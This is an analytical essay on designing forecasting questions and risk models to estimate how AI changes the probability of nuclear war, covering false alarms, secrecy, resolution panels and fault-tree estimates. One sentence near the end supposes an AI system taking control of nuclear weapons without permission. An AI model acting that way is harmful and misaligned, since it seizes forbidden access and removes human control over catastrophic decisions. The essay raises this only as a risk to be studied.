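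The OECD distinguishes incidents from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. The OECD's *French Defense Firms Expand AI-Powered Autonomous Military Systems* (2026) classifies the spread of these weapons as a hazard. A false alarm that a crew dismissed in time would probably be a hazard too, but a question about nuclear risk should include such events.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues for counting near misses and other warning signs. It compares this with the rules of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which require some malfunctions to be reported even if they harm nobody.

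### Involved or to blame

A rule that counts any incident in which AI was present is the easiest to apply, but nearly every incident will meet it once armed forces use AI widely.

Settling the question by whether AI caused the incident is closer to what people want to know. The organisers of the 2022 tournament used a strict but-for test to decide whether nuclear weapons had caused a catastrophe, meaning that it would not have happened without them. A question writer could apply the same test to AI, though it works better for false alarms than for wars. Nobody can rerun a war without AI, but after a false alarm engineers can feed the recorded sensor data into another program and see whether it also raises the alarm.

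They would still need to know what to compare it with. "Without AI" could mean using the older software that AI replaced, or using no software at all. These two comparisons can give opposite answers, as the test on the 1983 false alarm below shows.

### What secrecy does to the answer

In the 2022 project, the answer on neural networks in NC3 was "yes" only if a country adopted one by 2028 and credible public reporting showed this by 2038. Wehsener and colleagues describe how one forecaster separated the two:

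| Country | Chance of adoption | Chance it becomes public, if adopted | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 35% | 21% |
| China | 70% | 15% | 10.5% |

This forecaster thought China was more likely to adopt a neural network, but gave it only half the chance of a "yes". The published figures measure disclosure as much as adoption, so someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the forecaster thought China was less likely to adopt one.

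The group medians, 20% for the United States and 15% for China, also combine the chance of adoption with the chance of disclosure. The American median would imply a 57% chance of adoption if the typical forecaster shared this one's 35% estimate for disclosure, but only 25% if the typical estimate were 80%. For China, a 15% chance of disclosure would imply that adoption was certain, so other forecasters probably thought disclosure was more likely than that.

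A "no" in 2038 would also be only weak evidence against adoption. By this forecaster's own figures, if no evidence has emerged by then, there is still a 49% chance that the United States adopted a neural network in time (0.6 × 0.65 / 0.79) and a 66% chance that China did (0.7 × 0.85 / 0.895). Someone who had said that adoption was impossible would nevertheless score better than this forecaster. A forecaster who thought American adoption was 30% likely and disclosure 70% likely would get the same score on the American question as this one, because both would enter 21%.

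Secrecy also affected other questions in the project. Forecasters generally thought a Chinese nuclear test was more likely than their 8% forecast, but doubted the public would learn of one. Some thought the United States and China might already have fielded armed unmanned vessels without anyone reporting it. They also expected large uses of AI in NC3 to be easier to discover than a network inside one component.

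Credible reports can also be wrong, which matters most for rare events. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI causes a serious false alarm in some period, and a 30% chance that the public finds out if it does. True reports add 0.6 percentage points to the chance of a "yes". If there is also a 1% chance of a convincing but mistaken report when no such alarm has happened, mistaken reports add another 0.98 points, so more than 60% of "yes" answers would be wrong.

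The best remedy is to ask forecasters for the two probabilities separately, as this forecaster gave them without being asked. Only their product can be scored, but readers would at least know what each forecaster thought about AI.

### Waiting ten years

The project dealt with secrecy by leaving a ten-year gap between 2028 and 2038. In that time officials retire and write memoirs, governments release documents, and journalists find people willing to talk. A longer wait makes the final answer more accurate, so it is better if the question writer wants to learn what happened.

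With such a distant deadline, the result comes too late to teach anyone much. Forecasters who answered in 2022 may wait more than fifteen years for a score, and diplomats who wanted to know where to intervene would get the answer a decade after the period they cared about. The question could be settled as "yes" early if evidence emerged, but it can't be settled as "no" until the deadline. A review in 2030 that covered only settled questions would therefore overstate how often the answer is "yes".

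A platform could give forecasters some feedback while they wait by publishing provisional answers, for example after one year and after five. The difference between the provisional and final answers would show how much had been hidden.

### Who decides

There are four common ways to settle a question, and a writer can combine them.

| Method | What settles the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
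| Public reporting | Credible accounts published by a deadline | Secret events don't count, and false stories may |
| Official acknowledgement | A statement by the responsible government | Governments can stay silent or lie |
| Expert panel | A majority vote | Members may know no more than the public |
| But-for test | A finding that the event was extremely unlikely without AI | Someone still has to apply it, often with little evidence |

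Public reporting can leave a forecasting question unsettled even when the event is well known. In 2020 Chinese and Indian troops fought in the Galwan Valley, and 20 Indian soldiers died. The 2022 forecasters debated at length whether this clash would have met their definition of Chinese military action in contested territory, because public information didn't establish exactly where it happened or whether China had crossed the line of control. A question about one component of a secret warning system would be much harder to settle.

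The 2024 survey's rules for an inadvertent detonation are a better model, because they separate what happened from why. Williams and colleagues would accept a report from the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban as a sign that a detonation occurred. Its network of seismic, underwater sound, low-frequency sound and radioactivity sensors has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The detonation counts as inadvertent if the responsible party publicly admits it launched because it misread events, or if most of an expert panel believes it did.

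Either route is enough, so a government can't prevent a "yes" just by refusing to admit a mistake. But the rules for the three kinds of detonation overlap. A detonation counts as accidental if no one accepts responsibility, and as deliberate if the responsible party doesn't call it accidental or inadvertent. Taken literally, these rules would count a detonation as both accidental and deliberate if a state attacked and said nothing.

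The criteria for settling a question about AI's role should also account for false admissions. A government that attacked on purpose might claim that its warning system had failed, and leaders who misjudged a crisis might blame a machine. An official statement blaming AI shouldn't settle the question if the panel has good evidence that the statement is false.

The panel would also need more time. In the 2024 survey, it gives its opinion on an unconfirmed incident one month after the question's deadline. That may be long enough to judge whether leaders believed they were under attack, but not to find out which program misled them.

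### When only a large war could settle the question

As with questions on human extinction, a forecaster who doubts that scores would survive a nuclear war has a reason to understate its probability.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a war is p, and that there is a chance s that anyone would still collect or care about the score afterwards. With a Brier score, the answer x that minimises the expected penalty is

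x = ps / (1 − p + ps).

If scores always survive, s is 1 and the best answer is p, the risk the forecaster believes. If the forecaster believes the risk is 5% but thinks there is only a 10% chance that scores would survive, the best answer is about 0.5%. If scores never survive, the best answer is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. For a regional war, s might be 90%, and the best answer would be about 4.5%, close to the 5% the forecaster believes.

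The incentive problem is therefore serious for a war that kills a tenth of humanity but fairly small for a single detonation. Larger prizes don't solve it, because nobody could collect them. Question writers can instead ask about smaller events that come first, ask about the same outcome with and without AI, and score people on how well they predict each other's answers.

### Smaller events that come first

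A useful precursor happens often enough for forecasts about it to be scored and is clearly connected to nuclear war. False alarms and unplanned changes in alert level are good candidates if outsiders can count them.

Existing collections of AI incidents are poorly suited to settling such a question. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they mainly collect cases reported in the media, which are probably a small fraction of the total. A false alarm in a warning centre is less likely to be reported than a chatbot's bad medical advice.

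In May 2026 a US House subcommittee proposed better records of AI incidents in the Department of Defense. Its draft section of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would set up a programme to report, track and analyse these incidents. The law firm Wiley describes the programme in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). Incidents would include cases where an AI system caused unintended harm, could foreseeably have caused it, or operated outside approved limits. A false alarm that a crew dismissed would probably qualify. Staff and contractors who reported incidents in good faith would have some protection from punishment.

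The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would cover false alarms less clearly. The incidents it lists are mostly theft, tampering, security flaws and dangerous behaviour that the Defense Department didn't already know about. A false alarm from a tool known to raise them might not count unless the Secretary of Defense decided that it should. But the bill would require logs and other records good enough for an investigation before the department used AI for its most consequential purposes. Its definition of these purposes mentions NC3. The uses that the Secretary would have to designate include choosing nuclear targets and carrying out a launch, but don't explicitly include early warning.

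Neither proposal would automatically give forecasters an answer. The House programme would rightly keep classified reports from outsiders. Congress could still require the department to publish a yearly count of serious false alarms involving AI, without details. Forecasters could then predict whether next year's count will be above zero.

Reporting rules also influence what people admit. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* defines an incident as an event that undermines a developer's claims about why its system is safe, and acknowledges that this would give developers a reason to make as few claims as possible. Similarly, a department that has to report false alarms might start calling them "anomalies".

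### The same outcome with and without AI

A question writer can ask forecasters for the probability of nuclear war in a pair of questions, one with AI and one without it. The writer has to word them so that forecasters don't mistake a sign of danger for a cause.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, illustrate the problem using mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are most likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. They propose asking forecasters to imagine that the policy starts immediately, with everything else unchanged, so that forecasters don't have to consider what would lead a government to adopt it.

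For AI, the pair could be:

- What is the probability that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within five years, by 2045?
- What would it be if every nuclear-armed state today replaced the AI in its warning systems with the best conventional software, and never used AI there again, with everything else unchanged?

If a forecaster answers 5% and 4.6%, the AI-attributable share for this channel is 1 − 4.6/5, or 8%. If the answers are 5% and 5.2%, the share is −4%.

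Nobody could score the second answer, because no state is going to do this. Paired questions show what forecasters believe about causes, but another method is needed to give forecasters a reason to think hard.

### Predicting other forecasters

The most developed method is reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used. In its standard form, each person predicts another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

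But other strategies can be just as profitable. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they all give the same forecast of deaths from pandemics. They could all answer zero without doing any work, or all do careful research and answer 500 million. In either case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Answering zero fails if they know that at least one of them will always do the research, which is one reason to recruit people with good records and a reputation to protect.

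To test the method, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one group that accuracy would determine the prizes, and another that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, a lottery decided the winners.

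The two groups with incentives were about equally accurate. Their median errors were 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations below the control group's average error, while the control group's median error was 0.34 below it. When the researchers scored the whole range of values that people thought possible, those predicting the panel did slightly worse than those predicting the outcome, but still better than the control group.

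It's doubtful how far this result applies to nuclear war. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the experiment wasn't really reciprocal, because participants predicted the forecasts of a separate panel whose prizes depended on real outcomes. With a question about AI and nuclear war, everyone would be predicting the forecasts of people who were also only predicting others. If they all assumed that the future would be like the past, they could earn excellent scores while ignoring AI.

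Secret knowledge is another problem, because someone who knows a relevant fact that the other group doesn't has an incentive to ignore it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This works for a fact in an obscure article, but not for one that a former officer can't legally tell anyone, such as that a warning system raises false alarms.

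The method could also favour particular conclusions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, superforecasters in the top fifth for predicting other people's answers in the 2022 tournament put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for those in the bottom fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The best predictors may have better judgment, but the median is also easier to predict for people whose own views are close to it. Giving the best predictors more weight would therefore reduce the published risk whether or not they were right.

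Karger and colleagues combined this method with questions about causes. Two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19, first as a baseline and then under each of eleven policies and two combinations of policies. Organisers could do the same with the pair of questions about AI in warning systems, preferably alongside questions about precursors that can later be settled.

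### A first draft

The following question is an illustration, not one that any platform has asked.

**Will an AI system cause a false alarm of nuclear attack between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2032?**

- AI system: software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data.
- False alarm: a warning system in a nuclear-armed state reports a nuclear attack that isn't happening, and the report reaches the officer on duty.
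- Cause: the alarm would have been extremely unlikely without the AI system.
- Evidence: credible public reporting by 31 December 2042.
- Judges: a majority of a five-person expert panel.

It seems reasonably precise, but each of three cases exposes a different weakness.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered the sensors.

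The draft's answer is "no", because the Soviet software followed rules that programmers had written. That seems right for a question about modern AI, but under the broad definition of AI in US law, the answer could be "yes".

The same thing could happen in 2029 with a neural network interpreting the satellite data. Sunlight would trigger the alarm again, and the officer would dismiss it. AI would have caused the alarm if the alternative were no warning software, but it may not have if the alternative were the 1983 software, which made the same mistake. The draft doesn't specify which comparison the panel should make, so two careful members could vote in opposite ways.

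Comparing AI with the conventional software that the state would otherwise use gives a better estimate of AI's effect on risk. If the AI makes only the mistakes its predecessor made, it hasn't added any risk of false alarms, even though news reports will name it.

The case also shows that ten years may not be long enough. The outside world did not learn what Petrov had done until the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Judges settling a similar question in 1993 could easily have got it wrong.

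### A warning that operators overruled

In this invented case, a new AI tool reports an incoming missile when older software would not have raised the alarm. The crew checks the radar, sees nothing and dismisses the report within three minutes.

The answer under the draft is "yes" because the report reached the duty officer. It would also be "yes" if the tool produced a low-confidence warning every week and crews had learned to ignore it. In that case, the question would probably be settled in its first month without anyone learning about the danger.

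Narrowing the question to alarms that reach national leaders would exclude the 1983 alarm, in which one man's judgment may have prevented something much worse. It would also make a "yes" so rare that we would learn little from it about forecasters' skill.

Asking about several levels of seriousness is better than asking about one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that crews will receive at least one confident false warning from AI, and a 2% chance that one will reach someone who can order a launch. Readers can then see how much the forecaster trusts crews to catch mistakes. The less serious incidents may also happen often enough to test the forecaster's accuracy.

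### A crisis based on a fake

In another invented case, a video appears during a border war and seems to show one country's president ordering a nuclear strike. The other country's leaders believe it and put their missiles on alert. A day later, analysts find that someone made the video with AI.

The answer under the draft is "no" because no warning system reported an attack, even though AI may have contributed to a far more dangerous situation than in the previous case.

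Broadening the question to include any false belief that AI helped create would cause new problems. Analysts may never establish whether a fake was made with AI, and a skilled editor might have made an equally convincing one without it. The leaders may also have been looking for a reason to raise the alert. Most importantly, the answer would combine two channels with different remedies, so a forecast of 10% could reflect unreliable warning software or gullible leaders.

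A separate question would work better: "Will a nuclear-armed state raise the alert level of its nuclear forces because its leaders believed fabricated audio, images or video?" This question doesn't mention AI, so judges would have to establish only that the material was fake and that leaders acted on it. The organisers could then ask forecasters how much lower their probability would be if nobody could use AI to make fakes.

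### The revised question

**Between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2032, will an AI system in a nuclear-armed state produce a false warning of nuclear attack that reaches each of these levels?**

- Level 1: warning staff receive it, and the system rates an attack as more likely than not.
- Level 2: someone who can order a launch or change the alert level of nuclear forces receives it as a possible attack.
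- Level 3: the state raises the alert level of its nuclear forces because of it.
- Level 4: the state launches a nuclear weapon because of it.

These rules apply at every level:

- AI system: software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data, and which interprets sensor data or advises on whether an attack is under way. Fabricated media don't count.
- Cause: the conventional software that the state last used for the same task would probably not have produced the warning from the same data. If the state never had such software, the panel compares the AI with the staff's usual procedures.
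- Evidence: released documents, an official statement or two independent credible reports. An official statement doesn't settle AI's role if most of the panel finds strong evidence against it.
- Judges: five people whom the organisers name in advance, including specialists in both warning systems and machine learning. They publish their reasons.
- Dates: provisional answers at the end of 2033 and 2037, and a final answer at the end of 2042. Without enough evidence, the answer is "no".
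- Forecasts: for each level, the chance that it happens, and the chance that enough evidence becomes public if it does. The product receives the score.

The 1983 alarm now counts as "no" at every level, and so does a 2029 repeat in which the old software would have made the same mistake. If the tool rated an attack as more likely than not, the overruled warning counts as "yes" at level 1 and "no" at higher levels. The other question covers the fake video.

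The revised rules still have weaknesses. Requiring the panel to compare AI with older software makes the cause clearer, but outsiders could do this only if a state released a great deal of technical detail. The panel would often have to rely on a former official's memory instead. The standard "probably" is also easier to meet than "extremely unlikely", which keeps the panel from dismissing most cases for lack of proof but makes mistakes more likely.

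Differences in openness between countries would also distort the result. If two states were equally likely to have such an alarm, but the public would learn of 35% of alarms in one and 15% in the other, 70% of the "yes" answers would come from the more open state. Organisers should therefore ask about each country separately where they can.

Finally, the question covers only false warnings that AI adds. To estimate the net effect, organisers would also need to ask how often AI helps a crew recognise a false alarm from older equipment. Governments have more reason to publicise those successes than false warnings caused by AI, so even two carefully matched questions could make AI look safer than it is.

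## Models that add up the risk channel by channel

A modeller can estimate the risk from each route to nuclear war, judge how much AI changes it, and add up the results. This shows how much of the total risk comes from AI, which a single probability does not. Engineers assess nuclear power stations in a similar way, because serious accidents there are also too rare to estimate their probability from past cases alone. Researchers built such models for nuclear war before anyone applied the approach to AI, and their work shows which inputs are supported by data.

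### The 2013 model of war by false alarm

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it wrongly believed the other had attacked. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could lead to it. In the American system, a false alarm has to get through three stages:

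- Missile Display Conference: one set of sensors signals a possible launch, and operators investigate.
- Threat Assessment Conference: a second type of sensor seems to confirm the first, for example radar after a satellite.
- Missile Attack Conference: officers brief the president and the secretary of defense, who must decide whether to launch before incoming missiles could disrupt the response.

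Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russia's procedures were roughly equivalent to American ones. They had American records of the first two stages from 1977 to 1983. The United States held 43 to 255 display conferences a year in that period. It held two threat assessment conferences in each of three years and none in the other four.

The third stage has almost no record. Barrett and colleagues knew of one case, in 1995, when Russian leaders considered a response after their warning system mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile. No leader has ever launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm. To estimate the chance that a leader would, they used the same reasoning as Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an average of one in three after a single case that did not lead to a nuclear launch. They acknowledged that the weaknesses of their approach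 may be most obvious here.

They put the chance of a severe crisis between the two countries at 0 to 6% a year, with 2% most likely, which corresponds to one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. A crisis would last between 13 and 30 days. During that time, leaders might act on one type of sensor instead of two, and could treat even an alarm that operators hadn't explained in time as evidence of attack.

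The computer then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from its range. The results below are yearly probabilities.

| Assumption | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would believe one only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

Under the first assumption, about half of the risk comes during crises. With average inputs, crises would occupy only about 0.16% of the time, so a day of crisis would be several hundred times as dangerous as a calm day.

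These results are high compared with survey estimates. In the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert gave a 1.3% chance of an inadvertent detonation anywhere before 2030, or about 0.23% a year. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, or about 0.02% a year. The model's median of 0.9% a year is about four times the experts' figure and about 50 times the superforecasters', even though the model covers only two countries.

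Barrett and colleagues thought some of their inputs were probably too high, including the chance of a crisis, which they based mostly on the Cold War. But they left out many ways the system could fail, which would make the total too low. The 37 years without such a war provide a weak check, because they would rule out only an average risk above about 8% a year.

They advise readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to particular outputs. For example, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to decide. It would fall to 0.5% if both secretly lowered their alert levels half of the time. A ratio between two model runs can be more reliable than either run, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. AI's share of the risk is such a comparison.

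In one of their tests, they assumed fewer false alarms, past ones included, and the risk fell by less than they might have expected. With fewer past alarms, officers had rejected fewer of them, so the method gave a higher chance that officers would pass the next one on. Anyone using the model to study how AI could improve warning software should change only the future alarms, or the benefit will look too small.

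### The 2018 model of every route to war

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to cover every important way that one state could come to attack another with nuclear weapons. Their model has two main branches. In one, a state knows that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons and decides to strike first. In the other, it wrongly believes that it is under nuclear attack and thinks it is retaliating. The yearly rate of nuclear war is

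λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

where λ_T is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke a first strike, P_T the chance that one does, λ_F the yearly rate of false beliefs that an attack has begun, and P_F the chance that such a belief leads to a launch.

The first branch has six scenarios. A conventional war with a nuclear-armed state among the main combatants, a proxy war, or a crisis without fighting could each escalate deliberately or unintentionally. The second branch has eight. In four of them, a nuclear weapon explodes and a state mistakes this for an act of war. The explosion could come from a stolen or otherwise unauthorised weapon, a weapon built by terrorists, an accident at home, or an accident abroad. The other four are false alarms caused by military exercises, harmless events such as the launch of a scientific rocket, human error, and technical faults.

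Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, which they thought was perhaps the largest such collection at the time. Only one of the incidents, the Second World War, did lead to nuclear war. The collection has no incidents for two of the scenarios, an unintended escalation of a proxy war and an accidental detonation on foreign soil. They looked harder for some kinds of incident than for others, and American ones are easier to find, so the number of incidents under each scenario is a poor guide to how often it happens.

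The model does not give a probability of nuclear war. To calculate one, someone would have to judge how close each incident came to nuclear war, and historians disagree. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine under American depth charges had a nuclear torpedo prepared. By some accounts, his fellow officer Vasili Arkhipov vetoed the launch. The submarine's communications officer later said the crew was never close to launching on purpose. If one reader puts the chance of a launch that day at one in three and another puts it at one in a thousand, they will calculate very different totals from the same record.

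Martin Hellman assigned numbers in an earlier model, which Baum and colleagues describe. He multiplied the yearly rate of events that could start a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis (0.06) by the chance that such an event starts one (0.33), the chance that a nuclear weapon is then used (0.1 to 0.5), and the chance that its use leads to full-scale war (0.1 to 0.5). The result is a 0.02% to 0.5% chance per year of a full-scale war starting this way. The whole 25-fold range comes from the last two inputs, for which there is no historical record.

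None of the 14 scenarios is specifically about AI, but AI could raise or lower the probability of most of them. Baum and colleagues expected better technology to make war caused by technical faults less likely over time, if governments bought it wisely.

### Published numbers for AI's effect

Hardly anyone has published channel-by-channel estimates of how AI affects the risk of nuclear war. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on catastrophic AI risks more broadly, where people usually express uncertainty through narratives or sets of scenarios instead of explicit probabilities.

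The clearest exception is a Rethink Priorities blog post, *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood*, which Oliver Guest wrote in 2022 to suggest research topics and edited lightly in May 2023. He thought his four pathways made nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30% more likely, and he divided the added risk among them. The last column is inferred from his figures using the share formula 1 − 1/1.3.

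| Pathway | Part of the added risk | Share of total nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons less likely to survive a first strike | 45% | 10% |
| Delegation of launch decisions to AI | 30% | 7% |
| Worse information for leaders | 20% | 5% |
| Autonomous weapons with conventional arms | 5% | 1% |
| All four | 100% | 23% |

Guest supplied every input himself and says the numbers only convey his subjective views and don't come from a formal model. The 30% determines the total share, which would be 9% if that figure were 10% and 38% if it were 60%. The division between pathways affects only which dangers look most important.

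His estimate assumes that nobody builds transformative AI in that time. Another post, *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, considers the case he excludes, in which AI automates scientific research and new weapons arrive much faster. It argues that this would increase the risk of nuclear war, partly because states would find it harder to make believable commitments. Guest also looked only for ways AI could raise the risk, so his 23% is closer to the gross harmful share than to the net share, which could be much lower.

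The first pathway contributes most, and it is also where other evidence most clearly contradicts Guest's estimate. The median participant in the 2024 survey wouldn't change their forecast of catastrophe if they learned that missile submarines had become easier to detect. Guest himself gives several reasons for doubt. Missiles in silos don't depend on hiding, an attacker would have to destroy all the hidden weapons at almost the same moment, and the United States could reportedly track Soviet submarines for much of the Cold War without a nuclear strike following. Removing this pathway and keeping the rest of his model would make the added risk 16.5% and AI's share 14%.

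Most of the 30% for delegation probably comes from the milder versions Guest includes, such as leaders who keep formal control but defer too much to software that reports an attack. The figure may otherwise seem high too, since his impression was that officials at SIPRI's workshops thought it would be crazy to give a machine control of a country's nuclear forces.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) is more formal but does not estimate how large the effects are. It examines how smaller wars could lead to war between great powers as AI improves. One of its models multiplies the rate of smaller wars by the chances that great powers join on opposing sides, that this creates pressure to escalate, and that attempts to calm the situation fail. The paper concludes that AI may raise all three chances, though it also mentions AI tools for managing crises.

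Modest effects can produce a large increase in risk when they are multiplied together. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises the chance of involvement by a fifth and the chance of escalation by a fifth, and that attempts at calming succeed 94% of the time instead of 95%. Failures then rise from 5% to 6%, which is also a fifth, and the chance of great-power war rises by 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). Kempkey and colleagues call an increase "highly likely" to express confidence in its direction, and they warn readers not to infer that it is large. Their outcome is great-power war, so estimating the effect on nuclear war would also require an estimate of how often such a war becomes nuclear.

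### How to add up the channels

The simplest method has five steps:

- Divide nuclear war into channels that don't overlap.
- Give each channel a yearly probability without AI.
- Multiply it by a number that represents AI's effect. Above 1, AI raises the risk, and below 1, AI lowers it.
- Add any channel that exists only because of AI.
- Compare the totals with and without AI.

If b₁, b₂ and so on are the probabilities without AI, m₁, m₂ and so on are the multipliers, and a is the probability for channels that exist only with AI, then

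P₀ = b₁ + b₂ + …

P₁ = b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + … + a

and AI's share of the risk is 1 − P₀/P₁, as before. Adding probabilities slightly overstates the total, because two channels could both produce a war in the same year, but at these sizes the error is tiny.

The inputs in this example are illustrative and don't come from any survey or model.

| Channel | Without AI | Multiplier | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
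| Deliberate escalation | 0.06% | 1.2 | 0.072% |
| Inadvertent launch | 0.03% | 1.5 | 0.045% |
| Accidental or unauthorised launch | 0.01% | 1.5 | 0.015% |
| Channels that exist only with AI | none | none | 0.005% |
| Total | 0.10% | | 0.137% |

AI raises the yearly risk by 0.037 percentage points, or 37%, and accounts for 27% of the resulting 0.137% total. Inadvertent launches contribute the most to the increase (0.015 points), followed by deliberate escalation (0.012 points).

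If AI instead mostly helps crews recognise false alarms, and the multiplier for inadvertent launches is 0.7, the risk from that channel falls to 0.021% and the total to 0.113%. AI's share of the total then drops from 27% to 12%. AI still makes every other channel more dangerous, so the multiplier for inadvertent launches would have to be about 0.27 for AI's net effect to be zero.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

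| Input | Lower value | AI's share | Higher value | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for deliberate escalation | 0.7 | 7% | 2 | 46% |
| Multiplier for inadvertent launch | 0.7 | 12% | 2 | 34% |
| Multiplier for accidental or unauthorised launch | 0.7 | 22% | 2 | 30% |
| AI-only channels | 0 | 24% | 0.05% | 45% |

The multiplier for deliberate escalation matters most because that channel is the largest. It is also the hardest to estimate, because it covers causes as different as exposed submarines and a state's fear of falling behind in AI.

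How the ordinary risk is divided between channels makes less difference to AI's share. Answers in the 2024 survey suggested that experts thought deliberate attacks and mistaken launches contribute about equally to the risk of catastrophe, while superforecasters thought deliberate attacks contribute about eleven times as much. If the 0.09% for the first two channels is split in those ratios, AI's share is 29% with the experts' ratio and 23% with the superforecasters'. Using the 2013 model's median of 0.9% for inadvertent launches would make that channel much larger than the rest, but would raise AI's share only to 33%. People can therefore disagree a lot about ordinary nuclear risk and still get similar shares for AI, as long as they agree on the multipliers.

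The risk from the AI-only channels isn't a multiple of the ordinary risks, so it doesn't have to fall when they do. If all three ordinary risks were ten times lower and the AI-only risk stayed at 0.005%, AI's share would rise from 27% to 45%. Someone who thinks deterrence works very well should therefore focus more on whether an AI system could start a war by itself.

There are good reasons to think this is unlikely. AI Frontiers argues that voters would punish a leader who proposed giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think we should always or almost always trust information from AI. The main historical precedent for automating launch decisions, the Soviet "dead hand" system, is also disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats it as a precedent, but Guest's reading is that soldiers in a bunker still decided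 whether to press the button. But public opinion wouldn't stop an AI system from taking control of weapons without permission, so it doesn't justify setting the risk from this channel to zero.

### The benefits that a list of dangers leaves out

A multiplier of 1.5 is a net effect. AI might prevent a third of inadvertent launches, reducing the risk in that channel from 0.03% to 0.02%, and also cause new ones that add 0.025%. The total is then 0.045%, as in the example. A modeller who left out the prevented launches would add 0.025% to the original 0.03% and get 0.055%, and would estimate AI's share of all nuclear risk at 32% instead of 27%.

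This mistake is easy to make because people usually start from a list of ways AI could cause a war, and the benefits tend to be less dramatic. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, mentions predictive maintenance (repairing equipment before it fails), which could prevent some technical faults. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that AI could make decisions more rational and improve cyber defence, but warns that it is also a powerful tool for attackers.

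A single change can both raise and lower the risk. In the 2013 model, the time operators need to explain an alarm varies. If they need y minutes on average and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained when time runs out is e^(−w/y). For example, if y were 2 and w were 10, the chance would be 0.7%.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that an AI model can recognise patterns faster than people. If this cut the average time needed to explain an alarm from 2 minutes to 1, the chance of an unexplained alarm would fall to 0.005%, about 150 times lower. But participants at Pugwash's workshop in Rome pointed out that checking AI's results may use up the time it saves. If checking took 5 of the 10 minutes and the average stayed at 2 minutes, the chance would rise to 8%, about 12 times the original figure. If both happened, the two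 effects would cancel exactly, so a modeller who considers only one of them could be wrong by a factor of more than ten.

The right multiplier may also differ by country. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) reports that American officials worry mainly that a warning system will raise a false alarm, while Chinese officials worry more that it will miss a real attack. A state that fears missing an attack may set the same software to be more sensitive, which would produce more false alarms. AI could therefore reduce the risk from one country's warning system and increase the risk from another's.

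### Overlaps and shared causes

The method works only if each possible war belongs to one channel. AI might expose a country's mobile missiles and make its leaders nervous, and a faulty AI warning might then persuade them to launch. A modeller could count this war under both deliberate escalation and inadvertent launch. If 0.005 percentage points of the increase in the example came from counting wars twice, the true total would be 0.132% and AI's share would be 24%.

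One solution is to sort wars by what leaders believed when they gave the order. The imagined war is then inadvertent, because the leaders thought they were under attack, and the multiplier for inadvertent launches has to include how much more nervous exposed missiles make them. Guest's pathways are harder to separate because he sorts them by what AI does, and AI-assisted hacking affects both the survival of nuclear weapons and the information that leaders receive. He avoids double counting by estimating the total first and then dividing it among the four pathways, but anyone who estimated each pathway separately and added the results could count some wars twice.

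Channels can also make each other worse. Baum and colleagues point out that high tension increases all four terms in their formula: the number of threats, the chance that each provokes a strike, the number of false beliefs, and the chance that leaders act on them. If rivalry over AI doubled every term, the risk would be four times as high. A modeller who raised one term at a time, with the others at their normal level, would find that each change adds only part of that increase. But a modeller who had already included the rivalry in each multiplier would count it again by adding a channel called "AI arms race". Kempkey and colleagues leave such interactions out of their models and acknowledge that their results could therefore be too low or too high.

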